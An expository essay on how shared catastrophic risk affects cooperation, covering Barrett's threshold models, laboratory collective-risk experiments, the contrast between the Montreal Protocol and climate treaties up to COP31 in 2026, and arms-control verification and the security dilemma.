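Suppose all six players have agreed to pay 20 euros each, and one of them leaves. The leaver would still pay up to 36 euros to avert the disaster, since having 4 euros for certain is as good as a 10 per cent chance of keeping 40. The other five can work this out, so they pay only 84 euros between them and leave the remaining 36 to the leaver. They keep 23.20 euros each, while the leaver keeps 4 instead of the 20 that staying would have left. In Barrett's words, "nature herself enforces an agreement" of this kind, because the threat of disaster deters a player from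 leaving as a court or a sanction might.

This enforcement depends on strong assumptions about the parties. The five members must commit themselves to 84 euros before the sixth responds, which is how a player wins at chicken. Barrett justifies this first assumption by citing the custom in international law that treaties bind the states that join them. The members must also trust the sixth player to calculate coolly, because a mistake or a fit of resentment would probably ruin all six.

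Barrett's main model is closer to climate change, because every reduction in emissions does some good whether or not the world avoids the threshold. One of his examples has 20 countries. Removing *q* units of emissions costs a country *q*²/2, and each unit that anyone removes is worth 1 to every country because it slows gradual warming. If the countries remove fewer than 600 units in total, which would be 30 each if shared equally, each country also loses *X* in a catastrophe.

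Suppose the other 19 countries each remove 30 units. A country that removes only 1 unit saves 449.5 in costs and gives up 29 in benefits from slower warming, so it gains 420.5 before counting the catastrophe. It will therefore remove 30 units only if *X*, its loss from the catastrophe, is at least 420.5.

Preventing the catastrophe is in the countries' common interest even when the loss is much smaller. Without a threshold, they would do best to remove 20 units each. Removing 30 instead makes each country 50 worse off, so together they should prevent any catastrophe in which each would lose more than 50. If *X* is 300, every country wants the others to help prevent the catastrophe, but none will do its own share. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which Barrett finds a treaty cannot solve with these numbers. If *X* is 1,000, the countries are in a stag hunt, and a treaty only has to assure each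 of them that the others will act. In this case the popular argument about shared danger is right, as long as everyone knows where the threshold is.

### When nobody knows where the threshold is

Suppose the catastrophe would still cost each country 1,000, but scientists know only that the threshold lies between 500 and 700 units, with every value equally likely. To be sure of avoiding it, the countries must remove 700 units, or 35 each. A country that removes 34 instead saves 34.5 in costs and loses 1 in benefits from slower warming. If everyone knew that the threshold was exactly 700, it would also cause the catastrophe and lose 1,000. With the threshold uncertain, it raises the chance of catastrophe only from zero to one in 200, an expected loss of 5. Removing the last unit is no longer worthwhile for the country, although that unit is worth 120 to the 20 countries together.

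A known threshold makes the expected damage jump at a single point, so the last unit needed to reach it is worth all of *X*. Uncertainty spreads the jump over 200 units, so each is worth only a small part of *X*. In this example, the only equilibrium is for each country to remove 1 unit, for a total of 20, which makes the catastrophe certain. The countries' best joint choice is to remove 700 units, which rules it out. Compared with a known threshold of 600, uncertainty increases the amount the countries should jointly remove but greatly reduces the amount they do remove.

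Uncertainty about the size of the loss does not have this effect. If the catastrophe is equally likely to cost each country 500 or 1,500, a country that falls one unit short of a known threshold still expects to lose 1,000. Barrett assumes here that countries care only about the average loss. A government that feared the worst case would have even more reason to do its share.

For other dangers, the risk may rise differently as effort falls. Hagel, Abou Chakra and colleagues (2016), in *Which risk scenarios can drive the emergence of costly cooperation?*, analysed a family of curves in which the risk falls as the group contributes more, and found that the shape of the curve strongly affects whether cooperation is feasible.

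Even a terrible catastrophe does not necessarily overcome the problem. The economist Martin Weitzman argued that if the probability of climate outcomes falls too slowly as they get worse, the expected benefit of cutting emissions is infinite. Barrett replies that every country should then mobilise as if for war, whatever the others did, because even a tiny reduction in the risk would justify any sacrifice. Weitzman's result requires potential losses to be unlimited. Kenneth Arrow objected that this puts an infinite value on a human life, while people accept small risks of death every day. If the loss is finite, however large, a country's incentive to act still depends on how much it can change the risk.

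Barrett jokingly suggests that countries could solve the problem by building a Doomsday Machine that would cause a catastrophe once greenhouse gases reached a specified level. This would work in his model because the countries would then know exactly where the threshold was.

### Four hundred students with poker chips

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested these predictions on 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, with ten groups of ten in each of four versions of a game. Each student had 31 euros and could buy up to 20 poker chips for a common pool. The first ten chips cost 10 cents each and the other ten 1 euro each. Every chip in the pool earned 5 cents for each group member, which represented the benefit of slowing gradual climate change. If the pool fell short of the threshold, each member lost 15 euros. The instructions did not mention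 the climate.

When the threshold was known, a group of ten students had to give 150 chips to avert the disaster. If everyone gave 15, each student finished with 32.50 euros, compared with 16 if nobody gave any. A student who gave nothing while the other nine gave 15 each would finish with 22.75 euros, so it was better to give 15 if the others did.

When the threshold was uncertain, it was equally likely to be any number from 100 to 200, so only 200 chips made a group safe. If everyone gave 20 chips, each student finished with 30 euros. But a student who gave only the ten cheap chips while the other nine students gave 20 each could expect 38 euros, because the group's risk of disaster would rise to only 10 per cent.

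In two further versions, the loss could be anything from 10 to 20 euros, and the threshold was known in one and uncertain in the other. Before giving any chips, each student proposed a group target and pledged a contribution. Everyone saw these announcements and knew they were not binding.

| Version | Average target proposed | Chips pledged per group | Chips given per group | Result in ten groups |
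|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold and loss known | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 avoided disaster |
| Only the loss uncertain | 149 | 144 | 156 | All 10 avoided disaster |
| Only the threshold uncertain | 166 | 158 | 77 | Disaster certain in 9, 93% likely in 1 |
| Both uncertain | 167 | 155 | 80 | Disaster certain in 7, 80–91% likely in 3 |

Of the 20 groups that knew the threshold, 18 avoided disaster. Of the 20 that did not know it, 16 made disaster certain, and the other four still faced a risk of at least 80 per cent. A computerised spinning wheel determined whether disaster struck those four, and it struck all of them.

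The students who did not know the threshold proposed and pledged more than the others but gave about half as much. If those in the third version had kept their pledges, their groups would have had about a 58 per cent chance of avoiding disaster. Instead, the average group gave fewer chips than the lowest possible threshold. In the versions with a known threshold, 98 per cent of students gave at least what they had pledged. When the threshold was uncertain, 82 per cent gave less than they had pledged if the loss was known, and 75 per cent did so if it was not.

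Economists call these announcements cheap talk because they cost nothing and bind nobody. A pledge is believable if its maker would want to keep it once the others believed it. Pledges meet this condition when the threshold is known, because a student who expects the others to give 15 chips each wants to give 15 too. When the threshold is uncertain, a student gains by persuading the others to give and then holding back. Students said afterwards that they had chosen their proposals partly to get others to contribute.

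The two groups that failed with a known threshold did so because one student in each gave far fewer chips than promised. It would be rash to count on dozens of governments all keeping their word.

Self-interest alone would have led students facing an uncertain threshold to give nothing, so the average of 77 chips shows some willingness to cooperate. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *Negotiating to Avoid "Gradual" versus "Dangerous" Climate Change*, tested how much of this came from the threat of disaster by running the game without a threshold. Groups gave an average of 49 chips. The threat of a disaster at an unknown point therefore raised contributions by more than half, and those chips earned money for everyone. But nine of the ten groups did not reduce the chance of disaster at all. A government may likewise report truthfully that its efforts are growing while those efforts do nothing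 to prevent the catastrophe it fears.

### How much uncertainty is too much

Giving the last chip costs a student 1 euro and returns 5 cents, so it is worth giving only if it reduces the student's expected loss by at least 95 cents. If the threshold may lie anywhere in a range of *w* chips, one more chip lowers the chance of losing 15 euros by 1/*w*. The chip is worth giving when 15/*w* is at least 0.95, so *w* can be at most about 15.8.

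Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this prediction in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* by adding three narrower ranges to the two versions they had already run. The average threshold was 150 chips in every version.

| Possible thresholds | Chips given per group | Students who gave at least what they pledged | Groups that made sure of avoiding disaster |
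|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 151 | 98% | 8 of 10 |
| 145 to 155 | 154 | 80% | 4 of 10 |
| 140 to 160 | 117 | 55% | 0 of 10 |
| 135 to 165 | 113 | 46% | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | 77 | 18% | 0 of 10 |

When the range was 145 to 155 chips, the six groups that did not make themselves safe still had some chance of escape, with a risk of disaster between 30 and 80 per cent. When it was 140 to 160, disaster was certain in all ten groups. Widening the range by five chips at each end was enough to make cooperation collapse, and the theory had predicted that this would happen between a width of 10 chips and a width of 20.

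The limit of 15.8 depends on the size of the loss. If the disaster cost each student 150 euros instead of 15, the same formula would put the limit at about 158 chips, and even the range from 100 to 200 would be narrow enough for cooperation. A greater common loss can therefore make up for greater uncertainty about the threshold. Barrett and Dannenberg did not test this, and no laboratory could stake amounts that resemble a real catastrophe. Applying the formula to a particular danger would require estimates of the loss, the cost of prevention and the range of uncertainty.

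### Warnings that arrive halfway

Uncertainty may shrink as a threshold comes closer. Some natural systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a sudden change, and scientists hope to use such signs as early warnings.

Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, added warnings to the collective-risk dilemma. They recruited 240 people at the University of Western Australia and put them in groups of six. Each player had 40 dollars to spend over ten rounds and would lose 90 per cent of what was left if the group missed the threshold. Players made non-binding proposals and pledges before the first and sixth rounds.

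Some groups knew that the threshold was 120 dollars. The rest knew only that it lay between 0 and 240 dollars. Before the sixth round, some of these groups unexpectedly learned that it lay in a narrower range, either 84 to 156 dollars or 108 to 132 dollars.

| What groups knew about the threshold | Average group contribution | Average chance of avoiding disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 120 dollars from the start | $119 | 90% |
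| 0 to 240 throughout | $101 | 42% |
| 0 to 240, then 84 to 156 | $109 | 38% |
| 0 to 240, then 108 to 132 | $124 | 61% |

The vaguer warning had little effect. The more precise one clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game. The chance of avoiding disaster also rose, from 42 to 61 per cent, but with only ten groups in each version this difference was not statistically significant.

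Even with the precise warning, only two of the ten groups paid the 132 dollars, or 22 per player, that would have made them safe. Most groups aimed for about 120 dollars, or 20 each, which left them with an even chance of disaster. At those odds, a player who paid 20 dollars could expect to finish with 11, while a player who paid 22 in a safe group was certain to keep 18. Players had some temptation to shirk, since one who paid 20 while the others paid 22 could expect 18.50. But the groups' proposals also averaged about 120, so the players were not even asking each other for enough to be safe.

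Hurlstone and colleagues conclude that uncertainty is less harmful when people play over several rounds than when they decide once, as in Barrett and Dannenberg's game. Their figures are weak evidence for this because the two games also differed in how contributions affected the odds. In Hurlstone and colleagues' game, the threshold range started at zero, so every dollar improved the odds, and an average of 101 dollars out of 240 gave a 42 per cent chance of escape. In Barrett and Dannenberg's widest range, the first 100 chips did not improve the odds. This difference may explain as much of the gap between the two results as the number of rounds does.

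A real early warning would also have to come in time. The players received theirs with half their rounds left, but a real system might show no sign of danger until it was too late for the parties to change course.

### Rich and poor players

Rivals who share a danger are rarely equally rich, and they may disagree about who should pay to prevent it. Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, studied this with 240 students playing the collective-risk dilemma at a 50 per cent risk. A computer made the payments for the first three rounds. In half of the groups it took 2 euros a round from everyone. In the others it took 4 euros a round from three "poor" players and nothing from three "rich" ones. This left each poor player with 28 euros and each rich player with 40. Every fund then held 36 euros and needed another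 84, or 14 from each player. Some groups could announce non-binding pledges after the third and seventh rounds.

| | No pledges | Pledges |
|---|---|---|
| **Equal players** | 5 of 10 groups succeeded | 7 of 10 |
| **Rich and poor players** | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

A poor player who paid 14 euros would have 14 left if the group succeeded, the same as the average from paying nothing and taking the 50 per cent gamble. The poor therefore did better from success than from gambling only if the rich paid more than an equal share of the amount still needed. A rich player could pay up to 20 euros and still do at least as well as by gambling.

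In the unequal groups that succeeded, the rich players made up the difference, and rich and poor players each paid about 20 euros over the whole game. In the failed groups, poor players paid an average of 18.17 euros and rich players only 12.83. In the fourth round, the first in which players had a choice, rich players gave an average of 3.17 euros in successful groups and 2.06 in failed ones. Tavoni and colleagues conclude that early generosity by the rich was decisive. It may well have reassured the poor, but the experimenters did not assign it at random, so groups with generous rich players may also have been more cooperative in other ways.

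The players judged fairness partly by their own position. In a questionnaire after the game, 90 per cent of the poor but only 62 per cent of the rich agreed that the rich should pay more in the rounds where players had a choice. The two groups differed on this even though all the players faced the same 50 per cent risk.

Poorer players do not always hold out for a fair division. In two other experiments on the dilemma, *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* and *When Fairness Is Not Enough*, they carried a disproportionate share of the effort. The first used starting sums of 20 to 60 euros and a 90 per cent risk, which may explain the difference. When refusing to pay means almost certain ruin, the poor have a strong reason to pay even if the rich are taking advantage of them.

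### Was the ban on communication to blame?

The best evidence for Barrett's explanation of Milinski's result comes from experiments that kept the same basic game but let players make proposals and pledges. Nine of Hurlstone and colleagues' ten groups with a known threshold reached it. They report that every group did so in an earlier experiment by Dannenberg and colleagues, compared with half of Milinski's groups, whose players could not communicate. The players came from different places and the experiments took place years apart, but the difference is large. Barrett and Dannenberg found similar results with bigger groups, 18 of 20 of which succeeded. The successful groups in all these experiments relied on promises that nobody could enforce, so they did not need the binding treaty in Barrett's theory.

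Barrett also cites Tavoni and colleagues' experiment, which supports him less strongly. Thirteen of 20 groups succeeded when players could make pledges, compared with 7 of 20 when they could not, so seven groups failed even though their members could communicate. Players had less to gain than Milinski's did, because at a 50 per cent risk success raised the expected payoff of a player in an equal group only from 17 to 20 euros.

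Half of Tavoni and colleagues' equal groups succeeded without pledges, compared with only one in ten of Milinski's groups at the same risk. One important difference is that the computer had already collected 36 euros from each of Tavoni's groups. This gave the players a common pattern to continue and made giving up less attractive, because they could not get that money back.

Communication also affects some players more than others. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports that it had no effect on committed free riders but helped cooperative players keep investing when their group had fallen behind. This suggests that communication mainly stops willing people from becoming discouraged.

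Barrett's explanation is therefore probably right when the threshold is known and the risk is high. It cannot explain the failures when the threshold was uncertain, because students exchanged the same kinds of proposals and pledges and then broke their pledges. Governments can talk for as long as they like, so they are unlikely to fail for lack of communication. Barrett and Dannenberg advise climate negotiators to look for penalties that work wherever the threshold lies, such as trade restrictions on countries that stay outside a treaty.

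## Ozone and climate: two shared dangers, two outcomes

Governments have already used trade restrictions of this kind to protect the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they have almost ended production of the chemicals that destroy ozone. They have negotiated over climate change for more than thirty years with far less success. Both dangers threaten every country, and both come from gases that spread through the whole atmosphere wherever people release them. If the prospect of a shared loss were enough to make countries act together to prevent it, they should have had similar success with both.

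### The road to Montreal

The main ozone-destroying chemicals were chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, which cooled refrigerators and propelled the contents of spray cans. In 1974 the scientists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina argued that CFCs would drift upwards and release chlorine, which would destroy ozone and let more of the radiation that causes skin cancer reach the ground.

The United States accounted for nearly half of the world's CFC use. As Sunstein recounts in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), American consumers soon cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, and in 1978 the government banned CFCs in most sprays. European governments declined to follow. Britain earned foreign currency by exporting CFCs, and its government listened to Imperial Chemical Industries, one of the largest producers.

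In 1985 scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by 40 per cent since 1957. The following year the American company DuPont, the world's largest producer of CFCs, supported an international freeze. It had earlier dismissed the danger as speculative, but had since made progress on substitutes. At Montreal in September 1987, governments agreed to halve CFCs by 1998, a compromise between an American proposal to cut them by 95 per cent and a European proposal to freeze them. Three years later they agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000.

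### What restraint was worth to the United States

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated at the time what the treaty would mean for Americans, in billions of 1985 dollars.

| | Benefits | Costs | Net benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The United States acts alone** | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |
| **Other countries also take part** | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |

On these figures, acting alone would gain the United States 1,373 at a cost of 21. The EPA would have had to overstate the benefits by a factor of more than 65 for acting alone to cost more than it gained.

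The estimate was rough. It depended on a forecast of more than five million skin cancer deaths by 2165, and the analysts gave unusual weight to benefits in the distant future. The agency may also have wanted the treaty to look good. But the president's Council of Economic Advisers reached a similar conclusion, which helped settle a dispute within the Reagan administration.

The EPA's forecasts of ozone loss explain why the United States wanted a treaty even though it had much to gain by acting alone.

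| Share of ozone lost | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| **No controls** | 15.7% | 50% |
| **The United States acts alone** | 10.4% | 49% |
| **Other countries also take part** | 1.9% | 1.2% |

The United States was pivotal for several decades but would hardly have been by 2100, because developing countries would by then have been using far more CFCs. It had a good reason to stop using them whatever other countries did, and another to get those countries to stop.

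### Payments and trade restrictions

India and China pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had been responsible for over 90 per cent of the world's CFCs. The treaty let developing countries increase their use of CFCs, up to a limit, for ten years before they had to cut it. Richer countries also paid into a fund to help them, starting with $400 million. The EPA expected other countries' participation to be worth an extra $2,202 billion to the United States, more than 5,000 times the fund's initial amount.

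The treaty also restricted members' trade with non-members, first in the chemicals themselves and later in products that contained them. Suppose a country saves 5 by staying out, and its trade in these goods with each of 150 other countries is worth 0.1 to it. It can trade them only with countries that have made the same choice about joining. If 60 of the others have joined, the country gets 6 from joining and 14 from staying out, of which 9 is trade. If 120 have joined, it gets 12 from joining and 8 from staying out.

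Restrictions like these can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which a country wants to join once enough others have. This works only if some countries join first for other reasons, which the United States and several others had at Montreal. The restrictions also gave companies less reason to move factories to countries outside the treaty, a risk DuPont had warned about.

Nearly every country joined, so it is hard to tell which joined for the money, which to protect their trade and which because they feared skin cancer. Sunstein emphasises each country's own costs and benefits. He notes that Barrett, whose work he draws on, puts more weight on enforcement and on the risk that production would move elsewhere.

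### How much did fear explain?

Fear of skin cancer and blindness accounts for the large benefits in the American calculations. The hole over Antarctica also changed the negotiations, which ten years of theory had failed to do. Frightened consumers gave up spray cans, with little hardship, before any law required it.

The British and American governments had access to the same science, and their citizens had similar reasons to fear skin cancer, yet the two governments took opposite positions on a ban for most of a decade. The clearest difference between them was what a ban would do to their industries. ICI changed its mind once it saw how much it might earn from substitutes, and by 1990 European governments were pressing for a full phase-out.

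Fear may have reduced the costs as well. Public alarm and the 1978 ban gave American companies a reason to look for substitutes early, and a treaty then gave them the prospect of a world market. Sunstein thinks DuPont's motives remain unclear, since the company also had a reputation to protect and CFCs were not especially profitable. Fear was probably necessary for the treaty, but if the substitutes had been expensive or dangerous, fear might have led only to the freeze that Europe first proposed.

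### Kyoto, Copenhagen and Paris

Governments have tried three main approaches to limiting greenhouse gases.

| Agreement | What countries agreed to | What happened if they fell short |
|---|---|---|
| **Kyoto Protocol, 1997** | Binding limits on rich countries' emissions | They had to make up the shortfall later, plus 30 per cent |
| **Copenhagen Accord, 2009** | A 2°C limit on warming and voluntary national pledges | Nothing |
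| **Paris Agreement, 2015** | Warming "well below" 2°C, and 1.5°C if possible; each country sets its own pledge and reports on it | Other countries could see the failure, but there was no penalty |

Kyoto's penalty was weaker than it looks, because a country could avoid it by leaving the treaty or refusing a new target. Canada announced in 2011 that it would leave. China and India had no emissions limits under the treaty. The United States withdrew in March 2001. In *Estimates of the Costs of Kyoto-Marrakesh Versus The McKibbin-Wilcoxen Blueprint*, Wilcoxen and McKibbin (2004) thought it very unlikely that Kyoto would cut emissions significantly.

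Barrett says that Kyoto failed mainly for lack of enforcement. This is a good explanation for countries that joined and then missed their targets, but less convincing for the United States. According to Sunstein, some of the most influential analyses found that the United States would lose from Kyoto even if every member complied. A country in that position isn't in a prisoner's dilemma, and a guarantee that others would comply would not persuade it to join. The Senate, which had voted 80 to 2 for strong action on ozone in 1987, voted 95 to 0 in 1997 against the kind of treaty that Kyoto became.

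Copenhagen and Paris attracted more countries by letting each choose its own contribution. Hurlstone, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperation studies of catastrophe avoidance*, compare the Paris system to the non-binding pledges that helped groups in some laboratory games. But they note that countries made their pledges in different forms, so it was hard to tell who was offering a fair share. The pledges at that time would have limited warming to only about 2.7°C.

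### The gap at the end of 2026

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares countries' pledges with the cuts they need to make. Its October 2026 report, summarised in Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), estimated global emissions in 2025 at the equivalent of 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, about the same as in 2024. Emissions have grown by an average of 0.8 per cent a year since 2016, down from 1.7 per cent between 1990 and 2015. The cuts below are relative to 2025.

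| | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| **Needed to bring warming back to 1.5°C by 2100** | 18% | 45% |
| **Pledged, if countries do everything they have promised** | 5–8% | 11–15% |

Even the first path lets warming reach 1.7 to 1.8°C before it falls, because UNEP now considers it impossible to stay below 1.5°C throughout. *UN projections say world is losing ground* (Borenstein, 2026) reports that the world is heading for 2.6°C by 2100 if countries keep their pledges and 2.8°C on current policies. A year earlier, UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) had put warming at 2.3 to 2.5°C if countries kept their pledges.

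UNEP also changed the path against which it measures the gap, because the old goal had gone out of reach. The new goal allows more warming. The summary reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) puts the gap in 2035 at 16 billion tonnes, but it would have been 25 billion against the previous year's path. The difference of 9 billion tonnes comes from the change of path, not from cuts by countries.

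The United States left the Paris Agreement on 27 January 2026 and is due to leave the underlying UN climate convention in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026). Almost all other countries remain members. By mid-November, 167 parties had submitted new pledges and 140 had filed their first progress reports, according to the COP31 Presidency's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026).

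That document was a draft of the main political agreement for the annual climate conference, held that month in Antalya, Turkey. The conference did not adopt it. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the European Union, Britain and several vulnerable countries rejected the final version, which lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels. European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) adds that a small group of countries had blocked such references. Because the conference works by consensus, each side could block what the other wanted. Under the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, a two-thirds majority can tighten the controls on a listed chemical for every member.

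The UN's climate chief takes a more favourable view of the past decade. In *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery*, Stiell (2026) credits UN cooperation with reducing expected warming from well over 4°C to about 2.6°C. Some of that reduction came from solar and wind power, which grew faster than even optimistic forecasts predicted. Climate policies helped make them cheap, so the effects of policy and technology cannot be neatly separated, but Stiell's comparison attributes the whole reduction to the treaties. The comparison also depends on countries keeping their pledges.

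### The same danger from another gas

Manufacturers replaced many CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm the ozone layer but trap a great deal of heat. In 2016 the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to cut HFCs too. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), almost all parties have met their first targets, and world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023.

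HFCs and carbon dioxide contribute to the same danger, and the same countries negotiate about both. Whichever gas a country cuts, the benefits arrive slowly, the threshold for catastrophe is equally uncertain, and some countries are much more exposed than others. These obstacles did not stop governments from making a working agreement on HFCs. The main differences from carbon dioxide are that HFCs have a narrow range of uses, substitutes are available, and the treaty came with an established fund.

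The comparison has limits, since the first cuts are usually the easiest. Emissions of fluorinated gases, which include HFCs, still rose in 2025, probably in part because old equipment leaks. Money is also getting tighter. An expert panel estimated that the fund would need $1.230–1.692 billion for 2027 to 2029 (allAfrica, *Rwanda*, 2026), but members approved $695 million (EcoPortal, *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares*, 2026). Even so, the HFC result makes it difficult to blame any one of the obstacles that HFCs share for the failure on carbon dioxide.

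### Cost, numbers and domestic interests

Cost explains much of the remaining difference between the two outcomes. CFCs had a limited set of uses, while burning coal, oil and gas powers most of the world economy. Magraw (2008) objected that Sunstein had underestimated how many more activities cause climate change and how many more measures are needed to address it. This is a fair criticism of treating the two problems as similar, but it also helps explain why cutting carbon dioxide looked so expensive.

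If cost is the main obstacle, emissions should grow more slowly or fall as substitutes become cheap, even without a stronger treaty. The slower growth in emissions since 2016 fits this. Stiell says that more than 90 per cent of new renewable power projects now produce electricity more cheaply than their fossil-fuel equivalents. But building a cheap solar farm does not by itself close an existing coal plant, and total emissions have not yet clearly fallen.

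The number of countries matters less than it might seem, because nearly every country joined the ozone treaty as well. The two problems differed in how much one country could achieve alone. The EPA thought the United States alone could prevent more than a third of the ozone loss that the treaty would prevent by 2050. The recent reversal of American climate policy will probably add 0.1°C to warming by 2100, according to Anne Olhoff, who led UNEP's report. The climate scientist Bill Hare told Borenstein this would expose another 140 million people to dangerous heat. Most of them presumably live outside the United States, so an American government that considers only its own citizens will ignore most of the damage.

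Domestic interests are hard to separate from cost, since the companies that would pay for a policy usually lobby against it. Such interests can affect policy even when the country as a whole would gain from the policy they oppose. Demand for electricity and a recovery in coal power drove American emissions up by 133 million tonnes in 2025. Hare, a critic of the administration, accused it of blocking renewables while subsidising coal. If he is right, the government is protecting coal from a cheaper competitor, and lower costs alone won't change its policy.

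The delay before benefits arrive is a weaker explanation for the different outcomes, because protecting the ozone layer also involved long delays. Some CFCs stay in the atmosphere for a century or more, and the EPA counted benefits as far ahead as 2165. But delay weakens the case for a policy more when its benefits are only slightly larger than its costs, as many governments have believed about climate policy.

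The uncertain threshold better explains why fear of catastrophe has not overcome these other obstacles. In Barrett's model countries need a known threshold, but the 2°C limit named at Copenhagen is a political target, and nobody knows that damage would jump there. The ozone treaty succeeded without a known threshold because reducing CFCs was worthwhile for the United States anyway.

### Is climate damage too unequal to count as shared?

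One could object that climate change is not really a common loss, because the harm falls so unevenly. Health Policy Watch's *World has missed 1.5C warming target, UN declares* reports UNEP's warning that on small islands "the collapse of habitability has already begun". A rich country with a mild climate faces nothing comparable in the near future.

Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment by Maxwell Burton-Chellew and others that tested how such differences affect cooperation. Groups of six played the collective-risk dilemma. In the unequal groups, two rich players had 80 euros each and four poor players had 20 each.

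| Group | Groups that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Equal wealth and equal risk | 88% |
| Unequal wealth, equal risk | 63% |
| Rich players at greater risk | 75% |
| Poor players at greater risk | 13% |

The group could avoid disaster if everyone paid half of their money, which would leave a rich player with 40 euros. When the rich were at greater risk, they had a 90 or 95 per cent chance of losing everything if the group failed, so a rich player who paid nothing in a failing group could expect to keep at most 8 euros. When the poor were at greater risk, the chance for the rich was only 50 or 65 per cent, and the same player could expect to keep 40 or 28 euros. A rich player facing a 50 per cent risk therefore had no financial reason to pay half.

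The risk from ozone depletion was also unequal, but in a way that helped cooperation. Skin cancer mainly threatens light-skinned people, who were the majority in the countries that produced the most CFCs. The ozone case therefore resembled the groups in which the rich were at greater risk, while climate change is closer to the groups in which the poor were.

Hurlstone and colleagues reply that the rich will suffer too, and may be underestimating how much. They suggest that negotiators try to convince rich countries that climate change threatens everyone with ruin. Climate change is still a shared danger if the losses are unequal, but a country that expects to lose little has less reason to act. Convincing rich countries that they have more to lose would help, although each would still have a reason to let others cut emissions.

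Cheaper policies may not solve this problem. Orszag and Dinan (2008) argued that a worldwide system of incentives could lower the cost of cutting emissions but would be much less likely to change how the benefits are distributed. The objection is weaker where clean power is already cheaper, since a country can then gain from switching even if it expects little climate damage.

### Could trade restrictions work for carbon?

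The European Union now charges importers for the carbon emitted in making some goods, such as steel and cement. If enough large economies did the same, countries that exported to them would have a reason to cut emissions regardless of where the climate threshold lay.

The method is harder to apply to carbon than to CFCs. Customs officers can identify a shipment of CFCs, but a steel bar made with coal looks the same as one made with clean power. The charge has also divided the countries whose cooperation it is meant to encourage. Writing for the campaign group Third World Network, Chatterjee and Kung (2026) report in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* that many developing countries object to it as a trade measure imposed without their agreement. The members of the Montreal Protocol agreed on their restrictions together, and the richer ones paid poorer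 countries to comply. At Antalya, countries could not agree on a proposed target of $120 billion to help poorer countries adapt to a hotter climate.

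## Fear of being cheated: atomic control, biological weapons and nuclear treaties

A country that secretly broke a weapons treaty could gain a military lead over a rival that kept it, whereas cheating on the ozone treaty could bring in some money from banned chemicals. Two governments may therefore both prefer a weapons treaty to an arms race and still fail to sign one, because each fears what would happen if it complied and the other cheated.

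### What inspectors have to catch

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a state ranked getting ahead at 4, mutual restraint at 3 and an arms race at 2. Suppose the two states sign a treaty, and each will arm if it catches the other cheating. If these ranks are treated as amounts and inspectors catch a cheat with probability *p*, cheating is worth 4 − 2*p* on average, compared with 3 for mutual restraint. A state therefore does better to comply if *p* is more than one half.

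Detecting a violation is not enough if a state learns of a secret arsenal only when the weapons are ready, because it has still fallen behind, an outcome worth 1. The American strategist Fred Iklé made this point in 1961. DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, repeated it in a speech to the Conference on Disarmament (*Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, 2026). He quoted Iklé's view that the political and military consequences of a violation are what count, since they determine whether the violator gains.

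Inspection can also endanger an honest state. An inspector who can find a hidden missile can report where the permitted ones are, which makes them easier to destroy. The Soviet complaint that inspection was spying therefore had some basis, since American planners would have liked to know what inspectors might see.

### The security dilemma

Even when no one cheats, a state that arms to protect itself may look like it is preparing to attack. Many of the things states do to make themselves safer make others less safe, which Jervis calls the security dilemma. The others then arm too, and each side mistakes the other's fear for hostility. Jervis connects this spiral to the First World War.

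Restraint is the remedy for a spiral but the wrong policy against an aggressor. Jervis points out that Britain tried conciliation in the 1930s, taking full account of Germany's supposed security needs, and war followed in 1939. A government that knows both histories still has to decide which kind of rival it faces. Knowing how much both sides would lose in a great war does not help it decide, because a frightened state and an aggressive one may both dread it.

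Scholars known as offensive realists conclude that states can almost never be confident of each other's intentions and must assume the worst. The political scientist Andrew Kydd argued in 2005 that peaceful states can always find a way to identify themselves. He proposed costly reassurance, a concession that a peaceful state would risk but an aggressive one would not want to make. Cutting an invasion force might qualify, because a state that hopes to conquer others loses more by it than a peaceful state does.

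### How a concession can carry information

Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, turned Kydd's model into a game played for money. Each player is either "benign", with the preferences of a stag hunt, or "hostile", with those of a prisoner's dilemma. Players know their own type but only the odds that their partner is one or the other. They play two rounds, and the table shows a player's payoffs in the second.

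| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Benign player cooperates** | $1.00 | $0 |
| **Benign player defects** | $0.67 | $0.33 |
| **Hostile player cooperates** | $0.67 | $0 |
| **Hostile player defects** | $1.00 | $0.33 |

As in the earlier stag hunt, a benign player in a single round should cooperate only if the partner is at least 50 per cent likely to cooperate. If only one player in three is benign, two benign strangers will therefore both defect.

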